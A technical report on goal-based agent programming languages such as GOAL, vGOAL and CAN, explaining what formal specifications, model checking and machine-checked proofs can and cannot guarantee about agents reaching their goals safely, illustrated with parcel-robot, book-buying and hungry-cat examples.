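# Goal-based agent programming languages and whether a specification can guarantee that agents achieve all their goals safely

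## What a goal-based agent program is and what a guarantee would have to say

Goal-based agent programming is a way of writing software for systems that must choose their own actions, such as mobile robots, spacecraft or air traffic management tools. The developer writes a specification that lists what the system takes to be true at the start, which states of the world it should bring about, and which rules or plans it may use. A separate program, the interpreter, reads the specification repeatedly and works out the next action each time. The running system is called an agent.

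A specification of this kind is fairly short, and much of it is in logical notation, so one can hope to examine it before the robot moves and conclude that the robot will meet every goal and do nothing unsafe on the way. How far that hope is justified depends first on how the guarantee is worded, because guarantees that sound alike can differ a great deal.

### The parts of a program and one turn of the interpreter

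Many agent languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of practical reasoning. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or false. Desires are the states it has reason to bring about, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, defended this division on engineering grounds, with air traffic as their example. A system that puts arriving aircraft in order receives wind data only from some aircraft at some times, so it needs a store of assumptions to update after each reading. It also has many objectives, which it may not be able to meet together. It needs intentions because the wind may change while it is computing the best course or carrying one out, which makes it risky either to recompute at every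 step or to follow a chosen course to the end regardless. An intention is a record of the chosen course, which the system keeps until something significant happens. In OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data, the sequencing agent kept its landing order until it believed that all aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next aircraft could make its assigned time, so a change of wind alone did not trigger a new calculation.

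Mental terms such as "belief" and "goal" are a convention in these languages. When presenting the language AgentSpeak(L), Rao (1996) remarked that working BDI systems tend to store beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. The belief base is a list of facts that the program adds to and deletes from. The goal base, in languages that have one, is a list of descriptions of desired states.

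Consider a robot that has to carry a parcel from a shelf to a loading bay. In AgentSpeak, the developer might give it this plan:

```
+!transport(P) : waiting(P) <- pick(P); deliver(P).
```

Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool give the general form as a triggering event, followed by a context and a body. Here the trigger is a new goal to transport some parcel P. The context is a condition on the belief base, namely that P is waiting on the shelf. The body is the sequence of actions to perform.

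*BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey by De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, reduces the interpreter to a loop of four steps. Suppose a request to transport parcel 7 comes in. The interpreter first adds the request to its event queue, along with any new sensor readings. It then updates its belief base from the readings, which might show parcel 7 on the shelf. Next it searches the plan library for plans whose trigger matches the event and whose context agrees with the beliefs, selects one, and makes it a new intention. Finally it executes one step of an intention, in this case picking up the parcel, and the loop starts again with the delivery still to be done. If a step in a plan is itself a goal, the interpreter looks for a plan to handle it and puts that plan on top of the first, so an intention can become a stack of plans for nested goals.

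Rao and Georgeff's own loop ends with two more operations, which remove desires the agent has satisfied and desires that have become impossible. An interpreter can perform these operations only if it has a description of what would satisfy the desire, and the plan above contains none.

### States to bring about and tasks to carry out

A procedural goal such as `transport(P)` names a task that is over when its plan has run. A declarative goal such as `delivered(P)` describes a state without specifying how to reach it. Researchers also call procedural goals "goals-to-do" and declarative goals "goals-to-be".

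*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, uses a hungry cat to illustrate the difference between completing a plan and achieving its goal. The cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Once the cat is on the chair, somebody moves the chair too far from the table. The plan has failed, but the cat can still achieve its goal, so it tries another route by way of a shelf. It happens to find food on the shelf and abandons the rest of the route because it has achieved its goal. In another version, somebody moves the food instead of the chair. The cat makes every jump as planned but finds the table empty, so it completes the plan without achieving the goal.

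Winikoff and colleagues note that a purely procedural program has no description of the state it should bring about, so it cannot check whether it has achieved a goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether two goals interfere with each other. An interpreter with that description can test for success directly, retry after a failed plan, and stop early if the goal is achieved by chance.

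The procedural approach did have advantages. Looking up a ready-made plan is fast, which matters when the surroundings change quickly, and a plan library ties each goal to some means of reaching it. Winikoff and colleagues argue that an agent should not adopt goals it has no way of bringing about, such as making it stop raining, even though such goals are easy to state declaratively. Because stating a goal does not provide the means of reaching it, a specification that guarantees achievement must include those means elsewhere.

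Languages have split along this line. The 2020 survey puts Jason, an interpreter for an extended AgentSpeak, on the procedural side and GOAL on the declarative side. Gwendolen, a language designed for rational agents, also has plans that determine how an agent acts on its beliefs and goals. A GOAL program has action rules instead of a library of ready-made sequences; the website of GOAL describes them as if-then rules over the agent's beliefs and goals. For the parcel robot they might look like this:

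```
if goal(delivered(P)), bel(waiting(P)) then pick(P).
if goal(delivered(P)), bel(held(P)) then deliver(P).
```

Delivering comes after picking, though no line states this order, because the first action changes the beliefs so that they satisfy the second rule's condition. If the robot drops the parcel back onto the shelf and registers this, the first rule applies again without any special provision for failure. If several rules apply at once, the interpreter picks one of the permitted actions arbitrarily, so a single specification can allow many runs. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022), a study of robot programming, gives this automated derivation of decisions as the main reason for choosing GOAL.

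The split is not absolute, because Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge showed in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* that a programmer can obtain several types of declarative goal in AgentSpeak by writing plans according to certain patterns. The declarative behaviour then depends on the programmer following those patterns, whereas in GOAL it is part of the language.

The main hope for declarative goals was that they would make it possible to prove things about agent programs. In the existing logics of belief, goal and intention, a goal is a statement about a state, but the programming languages of the time used the same words for structures made of actions. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues argued in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that this mismatch was the main reason nobody had managed to apply the logics to the programs. They designed GOAL to remove it, with a formal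 semantics that ties each statement in the logic to the program's behaviour.

Rao and Georgeff had already said that such a connection might let designers use the logic to build and verify agents that show "all and only the desired behaviours", provided the designers know how the environment changes and what behaviour to expect of the system. That is a large assumption, and much of the later difficulty comes from it.

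### What a sound specification promises

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) states the guarantee directly for vGOAL, an extension of GOAL for decisions in which safety matters. It calls a specification sound when "it can effectively achieve all goals" and "it always generates safe decisions under all realistic circumstances". It counts both expected and unexpected errors among those circumstances.

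A guarantee must cover both safety and achievement. A delivery robot could avoid nearly all collisions by never leaving its charging station, but it would deliver nothing. It might deliver everything by taking the shortest route through whatever stands in its way, but that would be unsafe. Computer scientists therefore distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from achievement properties, which require that something wanted eventually happens and are called liveness properties in the technical literature.

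Yang and Holvoet write that, for a sound specification, the vGOAL interpreter produces safe decisions without any external verification. This follows almost directly from their definition of soundness, and it leaves open how a developer finds out that a particular specification is sound. The definition is also vague. Somebody has to decide which circumstances are "realistic", unexpected errors are hard to list, and "can" in the first half could mean that the agents will achieve their goals or only that they might.

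"Sound" has an older, different meaning in logic, where a proof system is sound if every statement it derives is true. De Boer and colleagues prove this kind of soundness for their rules about beliefs and goals, showing that whatever the rules derive holds in every permitted combination of the two. This makes the reasoning trustworthy, but it doesn't guarantee that any agent reaches its goals, and one could use a sound proof system to show that a program is useless.

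"Specification" is also ambiguous. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018), a specification is the logical formula against which one checks a system. In vGOAL, it is the description of the agents from which the interpreter derives decisions. This report uses "specification" in the vGOAL sense and calls the formula a "property". Both can appear in the same file, because a vGOAL specification has a component named Safety that lists the system's safety requirements. A listed requirement can be wrong or incomplete, so even a perfect check establishes only that the agents satisfy the requirements as written.

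Goals and properties are easy to confuse because they can look alike when written down. De Silva and colleagues compare an achievement goal to the statement that a condition holds at some point in the future, and a maintenance goal to the statement that a condition holds in every state. Their example of a maintenance goal is keeping a battery charged. When the charge falls below 20 per cent, the interpreter starts a plan to recharge it. Establishing whether the battery ever runs flat requires a separate check of the property.

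### Reading a guarantee off a graph of states

A transition system describes everything a system could do, which is needed to check a property. It has a set of states, one or more of them marked as initial, a set of actions, and a relation that specifies which states each action can lead to from a given state. Labels record the basic facts that hold in each state. A path is a sequence of states in which each step follows the relation. It ends only if no further step is available, and otherwise continues forever.

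Model checking automatically checks a transition system against a property. It covers all possible executions, whereas testing samples only some. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* states that a GOAL program's decisions are safe if the equivalent transition system satisfies all the given safety properties.

The parcel robot needs only four states: the parcel is waiting, the robot holds it, the robot has delivered it, or the battery is flat.

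```
waiting --pick--> held --deliver--> delivered
                  held --deliver--> flat
```

The deliver action has two possible outcomes, and nothing leads out of the last two states. Researchers usually write properties of such a graph in Computation Tree Logic (CTL), whose operators combine a claim about paths with a claim about time. A means "on all paths" and E "on at least one path"; G means "in every state along the path" and F "in some state along the path", including the present one. E[p U q] means that on at least one path q eventually holds and p holds in every state before that. The results from the waiting state are as follows.

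| Property | In words | Result | Deciding path |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF delivered | Some path reaches delivery | True | waiting, held, delivered |
| AF delivered | Every path reaches delivery | False | waiting, held, flat |
| AG not-flat | The battery is never flat on any path | False | waiting, held, flat |
| E[not-flat U delivered] | Some path reaches delivery with no flat battery before it | True | waiting, held, delivered |

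A model checker can find the first two answers by working backwards. For EF delivered, it starts with a set containing only the delivered state and repeatedly adds every state that has at least one step into the set. This adds the held state and then the waiting state, so the property is true at the start. For AF delivered, it adds a state only if the state has at least one step and all its steps lead into the set. The held state is left out because it has a step to the flat battery, and the waiting state is left out because it has a step to the held state, so the property is false at the start.

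"The robot can deliver the parcel" and "the robot will deliver the parcel" are thus different guarantees, and the same four states satisfy the first and violate the second. Yang and Holvoet's phrase about achieving all goals could mean either. The weaker guarantee is of little use to somebody waiting at the loading bay, since it would still be true if the battery failed on nearly every trip.

The weaker reading, EF, is weaker than the everyday word "can". EF is true whenever a suitable path exists, whether the agent can choose that path or needs luck to reach it. Rao and Georgeff distinguish choice nodes in an agent's future, where the system selects an action, from chance nodes, where the environment determines the outcome. The fork at the held state is a chance node, because the robot performs the same action either way and the outcome depends on the battery. If the fork were a choice between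 two routes, a better rule in the specification could remove the bad one, but no rule about what to do next can remove an outcome that the environment determines.

A developer might add a step to the model in which a technician replaces the flat battery and the robot carries on, still holding the parcel. Delivery is then possible from every state, so the CTL property AG EF delivered, which was false before, becomes true. AF delivered is still false, because one path alternates forever between the held state and the flat battery. Now suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Without the technician, the probability of delivery is 0.9. With the technician, the probability of n failures in a row is 0.1 to the power n, which approaches zero as n grows, so delivery happens with probability 1 even though the endless path remains in the graph. Yang and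 Holvoet support both kinds of analysis, because they can turn a vGOAL specification into either a transition system or a Markov chain, a model whose steps have probabilities.

A much simpler repair is to delete the arrow from the held state to the flat battery, which makes all four properties in the table true. The deletion is justified if the robot checks its charge before it picks up a parcel and the charge reliably lasts for the trip. But the model checker returns the same answers if the arrow is missing because nobody thought of the battery. The checker examines every path in the model, but judging whether the model contains every realistic path requires knowledge of batteries and warehouses.

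Even a complete graph may describe what the agents believe rather than what happens in the world. A state in vGOAL consists of each agent's beliefs and current goals, so a label such as "delivered" records what the agent believes. Dennis and colleagues treat this restriction as an advantage. They propose to replace the property that nothing bad ever happens with the property that the agent never believes that something bad happens, which they can check without a model of the physical world. They state that the resulting guarantees are about the system's decisions and not about its external effects. A robot with a faulty charge sensor can satisfy such a property on every path and still stop between the shelves, holding the parcel.

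## GOAL: proving that a program reaches its declared goals

De Boer and colleagues designed GOAL so that a developer could prove an agent correct from its program text, without running the agent or building its graph of states. The developer proves a small property of each rule, and general theorems extend these results to every run. This can show that the agent will reach its goal, not merely that it can. But the result concerns the agent's beliefs and depends on assumptions about the world that the developer must supply. The paper's own example also shows how easy it is to make mistakes in a handwritten proof.

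### Beliefs, goals and commitment

The mental state of a GOAL agent is a pair (Σ, Γ), where Σ is the belief base and Γ is the goal base. Both contain formulas of propositional logic, which combines whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if" but cannot express a general statement about all parcels. The beliefs in Σ must be consistent with one another. A formula can be in Γ only if it does not contradict itself and does not already follow from the beliefs. Any formula that meets these conditions and follows from a single goal in Γ must also be in Γ. For example, an agent that wants to be at the bay with the parcel also wants to be at the bay, unless it believes it is already there.

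Rules and proofs use two operators to describe the mental state. Bφ is true if the beliefs Σ imply φ, and Gφ is true if φ is in the set of goals Γ. No goal may follow from the beliefs, so Bφ and Gφ are never both true. A proof can therefore use changes in the beliefs to establish changes in the goals.

Under the definition, each goal must be consistent by itself, but the goals need not be consistent together. An agent may have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema. De Boer and colleagues allow this because a goal describes a state to reach at some point, and an agent can reach incompatible states one after the other. In their logic, Gφ and Gψ together do not imply G(φ and ψ). If they did, the agent would also have the goal of being at home and at the cinema at the same time, which is contradictory and so cannot be a goal.

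Whether an agent has achieved "all goals" therefore depends on how the developer wrote them. A robot with separate goals of delivering a parcel and standing at its charger can achieve them at different times. If both must be true at the same moment, the developer must join them with "and" in a single goal. Two logically compatible goals may also need the same battery charge. The definition of a mental state allows such conflicts, and finding them takes other methods, which a later section describes.

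An agent's commitment strategy determines how long it keeps a goal. GOAL's default is blind commitment, under which an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved it. After each action, GOAL updates the agent's beliefs and then deletes from the goal base every goal that the new beliefs imply. A robot whose scanner wrongly reports a delivery therefore drops the delivery goal and stops trying to achieve it. A goal that has become impossible stays in the goal base unless the programmer has written a rule for dropping it.

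Such a rule uses the built-in action drop(φ), which deletes every goal that implies φ. For example, dropping "the robot has delivered parcel 7" also deletes the goal of delivering parcels 7 and 8. The action adopt(φ) adds φ as a goal if φ is not contradictory and the agent does not already believe it.

### Rules, runs and fairness

All other actions change the belief base directly and the goal base only as a consequence. GOAL's if-then rules, called conditional actions, have the form φ → do(a), where φ is a condition on the mental state. The action a can also have its own precondition. For instance, a shopping agent may have a good reason to pay but can do so only on the page that shows its cart.

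A run, or trace, is an infinite sequence in which rules take turns. On a rule's turn, the agent performs the rule's action if both the rule's condition and the action's precondition hold. Otherwise, nothing changes. The program does not fix the order of the turns.

A run can fail even when the rules are adequate, because the agent may keep choosing one rule and never another. A robot at the shelf might have one rule for picking up the parcel and another for scanning the shelf again, and it could scan forever. The semantics therefore admits only fair runs, in which the agent tries every rule infinitely often. This implements weak fairness, which means that the agent cannot forever pass over an action that remains available from some point on.

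An interpreter that goes through the rules in rotation is fair in this sense, while one that always takes the first applicable rule may not be. The proof holds for any interpreter with a weakly fair scheduling policy. But weak fairness sets no time limit, and it does not guarantee that an action available only for a while will ever be executed, which matters in the paper's example.

### From single actions to whole runs

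Proofs start from Hoare triples, a standard notation for the effect of a piece of a program. The triple {φ} a {ψ} means that if φ holds and the agent attempts action a, then ψ holds afterwards. If the action is unavailable, the attempt changes nothing, so ψ has to be true already.

For each action that changes beliefs, the developer writes down when it is available, what it brings about and what it leaves alone. Statements about what an action leaves alone go by the name of frame axioms, and there are usually many of them, because logic alone does not rule out that opening a web page empties a shopping cart. The developer writes all this for beliefs only. GOAL supplies the rules for goals, the most important being

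```
{Gφ} a {Bφ or Gφ}
```

for actions that do not drop goals. This is blind commitment as a triple: after the action, the agent either believes that it has achieved φ or still has φ as a goal.

De Boer and colleagues then define three kinds of statement about runs and reduce each to triples.

| Statement | Meaning | What the developer proves |
|---|---|---|
| φ unless ψ | Once φ holds, it stays true at least until ψ becomes true | Every rule, tried where φ holds and ψ does not, leaves φ or ψ true |
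| φ ensures ψ | φ unless ψ, and ψ does become true | The triples for "unless", plus one rule that makes ψ true whenever the agent tries it where φ holds and ψ does not |
| φ leads to ψ | If φ holds, ψ becomes true sooner or later | A chain of "ensures" steps, with a separate chain for each branch |

"Unless" expresses safety properties. If "φ unless false" holds, φ stays true once it becomes true. If φ also holds at the start, it is an invariant, meaning that it is true throughout every run. An "unless" statement is true exactly when all of its triples hold, so a single rule that breaks its triple makes the statement false.

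"Ensures" and "leads to" express achievement properties, and they need the fairness assumption. Suppose that φ holds and the triples for φ ensures ψ are all true, but ψ never becomes true. By the "unless" part, φ then stays true forever. The helpful rule would make ψ true whenever the agent selected it, and in a fair run the agent must eventually select it. So ψ becomes true, which contradicts the supposition.

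In terms of the four-state graph from the previous section, "leads to" corresponds to AF ("on all paths eventually"), with the paths restricted to fair runs. Proving a property this way takes less work than inspecting the runs. De Boer and colleagues point out that the number of runs grows exponentially with the program's size, whereas an "unless" statement needs one triple per rule.

### The agent that buys two books

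The paper's example is a shopping agent that has to buy Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Bratman's book on practical reasoning from an online store. It starts on its user's home page with a single goal, that it has bought both books. Its four rules, with the notation slightly simplified, are:

```
goto:    B(on home page or on cart page) and G(bought(book))
           -> do(goto_website(store))
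search:  B(on store page) and not B(in_cart(book)) and G(bought(book))
           -> do(search(book))
put:     B(on page of book) and G(bought(book))
           -> do(put_in_shopping_cart(book))
pay:     B(in_cart(book)) and G(bought(book))
           -> do(pay_cart)
```

The word "book" stands for either title, so each line abbreviates two rules. According to the axioms, going to the store always succeeds, and a search there always opens the right book's page. Putting a book in the cart opens the cart page. The agent can pay only on the cart page with at least one book in the cart. Paying buys every book in the cart and returns the agent to the store page. Every action also preserves the axiom that the agent is never on two pages at once.

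One safety step is to prove that status(book), once true, stays true. The paper defines status(book) to mean that the book is in the cart and buying it is still a goal, or that the agent believes it has bought the book. A book in the cart therefore stays there until the agent believes it has bought it. To prove this, it suffices to show {status(book)} a {status(book)} for each of the four actions a.

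If the agent has already bought the book, no action undoes the purchase. If the book is still in the cart, the frame axioms ensure that going to the store, searching and adding a book leave the cart's existing contents and the list of purchases unchanged. Since the agent does not come to believe that it has bought the book, blind commitment implies that it still has the goal. If the agent pays on the cart page, the book becomes bought. On any other page, paying is unavailable, so nothing changes. In all these cases, status(book) is true afterwards.

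The first achievement step is the agent's opening move. The agent is on the home page with neither book in its cart and both books as goals, and the claim is that this ensures the same situation on the store page. The search, put and pay rules apply only when the agent is elsewhere or has a book in its cart, so trying them changes nothing. Fairness guarantees that the goto rule is eventually tried, and it moves the agent to the store page. By the frame axioms, the cart stays empty and the books remain unbought.

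The full argument has seven such steps. The agent goes from the home page to the store page, on to the page of one of the two books, and then to the cart page. It returns to the store page, whether it has paid or not, opens the other book's page, puts that book in the cart as well, and pays. Joined together, the steps are meant to yield

```
initial beliefs and G(bought(T) and bought(I))
    leads to  B(bought(T) and bought(I))
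```

where T and I abbreviate the two titles.

This conclusion is false for the program as printed. The last step starts on the cart page with the second book in the cart and the first either there too or already paid for, and the claim is that this ensures the agent buys both. The pay rule completes the purchase, but the goto rule also applies on the cart page while any book remains a goal, and it takes the agent back to the store page. The agent cannot search from there because it has no wanted book left to put in the cart. It also cannot pay, because paying works only on the cart page and no rule leads back to that page.

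The agent then stays on the store page forever with at least one unpaid book. The run is fair because every rule keeps getting turns, though none has any effect. Weak fairness would have ensured payment only if paying had remained available. The safety property still holds because the books remain in the cart and remain goals, so status(book) stays true.

De Boer and colleagues write out only the first step and leave the rest to the reader, which is probably why the error went unnoticed. The triple that fails is easy to overlook because it concerns a rule unrelated to paying. Giving the goto rule the same condition as the search rule, that the book is not yet in the cart, fixes the error, because the goto rule then no longer applies once the agent has nothing left to look for. The printed fourth step also omits the condition that the cart page is open. With both corrections, all seven steps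 hold. The theorems about "unless" and "ensures" do not depend on the example, and checking the last step against them is enough to expose the mistake.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even for the repaired program, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will come to believe it has bought the books, and that belief could be wrong. If the bank declines the payment and the agent records a purchase anyway, the theorem still holds even though the agent has not bought the books.

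The proof depends heavily on the axioms about actions. In the semantics, an available action turns a given belief base into exactly one new belief base, and the example's axioms describe only success, so the store's website is never down and the search never returns the wrong title. An accurate axiom for the parcel robot's deliver action would say that it ends with the parcel delivered or the battery flat. This axiom would let one prove that holding the parcel leads to "delivered or flat", but no "ensures" step to "delivered" alone could be proved, because the required triple would be missing.

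The proof that status(book) is stable also assumes that only agents' actions change the environment. Jensen states this assumption explicitly in *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (2021). A store that clears abandoned carts after an hour violates it, so the proof does not apply there.

The difficulty is general. Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen, in *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (2021), recall Michael Winikoff's argument that in an error-prone environment, the claim that an agent will eventually succeed is too strong to prove. A more suitable claim would be that the agent succeeds where success is possible, but temporal logic is poor at expressing this. "Leads to" does not include that condition, so it has to be put into the axioms.

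### Checking the proofs by machine

*A verification framework for agent programming with declarative goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2007) presents the framework that Alexander Birch Jensen, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Denmark, later rebuilt in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that people use to develop proofs with some automatic help. A small trusted core checks every inference, so no step can be left to the reader. In Jensen's restatement, the framework has the same structure as in the GOAL paper, from mental states through Hoare triples to "ensures" and "leads to".

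Jensen and colleagues argued that agent programs are better suited to proof assistants than most software is. Proof assistants had succeeded with ordinary programs and hardware only in limited cases, because large programs take too much effort to verify. Agent programs are short relative to the behaviour they produce, because their languages have beliefs and goals built in. Model checking, the usual alternative, often needs simplifying assumptions to keep the number of states manageable. Yet a 2020 review of logic-based agent technologies did not mention theorem proving.

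Their first stage took about 400 lines and covered propositional logic, mental states and the axioms for B and G. It included a machine-checked proof, about 80 lines long, that these axioms are sound. In one departure from the original, Jensen and colleagues store only the goals themselves, because a goal base that included all their consequences would be infinite. They use the definition of G to derive those consequences.

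Jensen formalised actions and their effects on the mental state later in 2021, and the temporal logic in 2022. Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022) formalises the whole chain in about 2,400 lines, including the soundness of the rules for triples and the theorems that reduce "unless" and "ensures" to triples. It does not prove completeness, the converse guarantee that every true triple has a derivation. Jensen had also skipped completeness for the underlying propositional logic in 2021, explaining that it was much harder to prove and that soundness was enough to ensure that one proves only valid formulas.

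The formal version is stricter than the GOAL paper about when a goal persists. In the paper, a goal φ persists until the agent believes it has been achieved, unless the agent performs drop(φ). This exception is too narrow, because drop(ψ) also deletes φ whenever φ implies ψ, and drop(true) deletes every goal. Jensen's rule excludes all drop actions.

The other difference concerns the developer's axioms. The GOAL paper assumes that they are sound, but a developer could write axioms that contradict one another, which would make it possible to prove that any agent reaches any goal. Jensen requires a proof that at least one way of updating beliefs satisfies all the triples on the developer's list. This rules out guarantees derived from contradictory axioms, but it doesn't show that the axioms are true of a store or a warehouse.

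Jensen's example is an agent that must collect a block. It starts in a drop zone, goes to a room that contains a block, moves next to the block, picks it up, returns and puts it down. The proof that the initial situation leads to the belief "collected" has five steps, one for each action. Only one action is possible in every state, so the example doesn't cover the shopping agent's failure, in which a rule that is correct by itself applies at the wrong moment. Jensen notes that a program with several paths to its goal would need a proof for each path.

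Even so, the example takes about 1,100 lines, nearly half as many as the framework. Part of this is a proof that the axioms are consistent, which Jensen calls rather lengthy. He also says that proving properties by hand can become tedious and that Isabelle's default automation does not fit the structures involved. The framework loads in a few seconds and the unoptimised example in about a minute, so nearly all the time needed is that of someone who knows both the agent and the proof assistant. Jensen does not say how many hours this takes.

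The machine-checked fragment is also much smaller than the language that programmers use. It covers a single agent, and its formulas are propositional, so a developer has to name each block or parcel separately. Each action has only one rule, so the developer must merge any alternatives into it. GOAL's website lists modules for structuring a program and for processing percepts (the agent's sensor readings) and messages from other agents. The machine-checked framework, in which only the agent's own actions change its beliefs, has no counterpart to these modules. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* also notes that the Isabelle version gives high confidence but can express only a subset of GOAL programs.

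Even within the fragment, Isabelle checks a logical description of the agent, not the program file. Jensen started from real program code for the block-collecting agent but simplified it considerably. In separate work he had outlined a mechanical translation from GOAL code into the logic but did not formalise it. Isabelle would therefore not detect an error in the translation. By contrast, the model checkers described in a later section work through a language's interpreter and examine the code that will run.

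Hindriks extended the theory in *A verification logic for goal agents*, aiming for a logic that characterises GOAL programs completely. For agents that communicate, Jensen points to a framework that Nils Bulling and Hindriks sketched in 2009, and leaves its integration into the Isabelle version as future work. Mendez and Kampik (2025) considered the question for multi-agent systems in general in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, which *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites. The 2022 proof for the block-collecting agent remains the clearest example of a machine-checked proof that a GOAL program reaches its declared goal.

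## CAN: goals with written conditions for success and for giving up

The GOAL proofs concern goals that an agent can reach. A goal may also become unachievable, meaning that no available course of action can achieve it from the current state. The parcel may have burned, or the only route to the loading bay may be closed. By default, a GOAL agent keeps such a goal forever. An agent that gives up more readily wastes less effort, but it may abandon a delivery it could have made. The developer therefore has to decide when an agent should give up, and the agent needs a way to recognise when to do so.

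### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three strategies by how long an agent keeps an intention.

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention to bring about φ until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or it stops believing that some path still leads to φ |
| Open-minded | it believes φ, or it stops having φ as a goal |

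Suppose parcel 7 burns while the robot is on its way to the shelf. A single-minded robot drops the delivery once its belief base records the fire. An open-minded robot does too, because in this logic an agent can have only goals it believes are possible. It can also drop the delivery of an intact parcel if the customer cancels the order. A blindly committed robot keeps its intention, but the logic also requires an agent to believe its intentions are possible, so the robot has to reject the information that the parcel burned. Rao and Georgeff later described a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

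In their 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intends. One axiom rules out procrastination by requiring the agent to give up every intention eventually. The blind commitment axiom lets it give up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must come to believe that. In the case of the burned parcel, both axioms can hold only if the robot comes to believe, falsely, that it has delivered the parcel. Rao and Georgeff found the theorem less useful than one would like. The proof never uses the axiom that connects intentions with actions, so the agent would reach the same conclusion whether or not it acted on its intentions.

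For a single-minded agent, the theorem also requires that the agent keep believing success is possible until it succeeds. Rao and Georgeff concede that an agent cannot enforce this. They assume instead that the agent performs only actions it intends and keeps its beliefs about where those actions lead, which they consider reasonable in a world without surprises. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, and doesn't just believe it has, they must also assume that its beliefs are true.

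The single-minded strategy can also make an agent give up out of ignorance. A robot that loses its map no longer believes that there is a route to the bay, although it does not believe that every route is closed. Under the axiom, losing the first belief is enough to end the commitment. The axiom also does not specify how a program could work out whether the goal can still be reached, which is a question about the future.

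### CAN's goal construct

Winikoff and colleagues had the developer answer that question in advance. Their language CAN, short for Conceptual Agent Notation, has a goal construct with three parts:

```
Goal(s, P, f)
```

The agent tries to achieve the success condition s by using the plans in P, and the goal fails if the failure condition f becomes true. Both conditions are formulas about the agent's present beliefs, and they must never be true together. The choice of f determines the commitment strategy. A condition that is never true produces blind commitment, and a condition that describes impossibility produces single-minded commitment. (Winikoff and colleagues call the latter "open minded", which does not match the 1991 definitions.)

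For the parcel robot, s could be `delivered(7)` and f could be `burned(7)`, with one plan for the main aisle and another for the side aisle. The interpreter first checks both conditions. If the parcel is already at the bay, the goal succeeds without any action. Otherwise the interpreter puts s and f on a watch list and starts a plan, such as the one for the main aisle. From then on, the rule that checks the watch list takes precedence over every other rule.

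If a warehouse worker carries the parcel to the bay and the robot registers this, the interpreter stops the plan at whatever step it has reached, and the goal succeeds. If the robot learns that the parcel has burned, the interpreter also stops the plan, but the goal fails.

If the main aisle is blocked, the plan fails but the goal does not, and the interpreter tries the side aisle. If that plan also fails, the interpreter restores the original set of plans and starts again, because neither s nor f is true. It does the same when a plan finishes without making s true.

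When one goal is nested inside another, the interpreter monitors the conditions of both. If the robot pauses to recharge during the delivery, the interpreter still checks for `burned(7)`. If that becomes true, the interpreter stops the recharging too, and the delivery fails.

Winikoff and colleagues show that the pursuit of a goal stops if and only if s or f becomes true. A goal can therefore succeed, fail or run forever, and the construct alone does not determine which. Some languages have adopted the success condition without a matching condition for impossibility. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) extends plans in Jason and ASTRA, another agent language, with a "goal condition" that ends a plan once it becomes true. The interpreter checks the outermost goal first, because dropping it removes all the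 goals nested inside it.

### Failure conditions that are missing or too broad

Ideally, f would be true exactly when no path leads to s, or in CTL terms when EF s is false. The cat program that Winikoff and colleagues published shows how a developer can miss this in both directions. Slightly simplified, its relevant lines are:

```
become_hungry <- Goal(not hungry, sate_hunger, fail)
sate_hunger   <- reach_food; eat_food
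reach_food    <- Goal(at_food, find_food, no_food)
find_food     : not no_food
              <- survey; plan_path; follow_path
```

Suppose the cat has searched the house and knows it contains no food. The condition `no_food` is true, so the inner goal fails, and `sate_hunger` fails with it. The outer goal remains because the cat is still hungry and that goal's failure condition, `fail`, is never true. The interpreter restarts `sate_hunger`, which fails the same way, and this repeats forever without the cat taking a step. If the developer replaced `fail` with "the cat has searched everywhere and found no food", the loop would end. But if somebody filled the cat's bowl an hour later, the cat would no longer have the goal unless another rule made it adopt the goal again.

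The inner goal's failure condition, `no_food`, is too broad. The program defines it as the absence of any place with food. Suppose there is food on the table but the cat has not looked yet. In the published example, the cat's initial beliefs include its location and the jumps it can make, but nothing about food. The prototype interpreter was written in Prolog, which ordinarily treats a fact it cannot derive as false. On that reading, `no_food` is true from the start, so the inner goal fails before the cat surveys the room. The outer goal keeps restarting it, and the cat starves even though food is available. The published trace avoids this only because, in its first step, the cat already believes there is food on the table.

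An interpreter could instead treat a missing fact as unknown. The inner goal would then not fail at the start, but a belief base that contains only positive facts could never establish that there is no food anywhere. The failure condition would never become true, so the inner goal could never fail. A better condition is that the cat has completed a survey and knows of no food, with missing facts counted as false. The context of `find_food` also needs correcting, because it lets the cat survey the room only if it already knows where some food is.

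Developers can limit the number of attempts instead of specifying when a goal is impossible. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an agent that gives up after n failures drops a reachable goal with probability (1 − p)^n. With three attempts, this probability is one in a thousand if p = 0.9 and slightly more than half if p = 0.2. A sensible limit therefore depends on how reliable the action is, which can change as a robot wears out.

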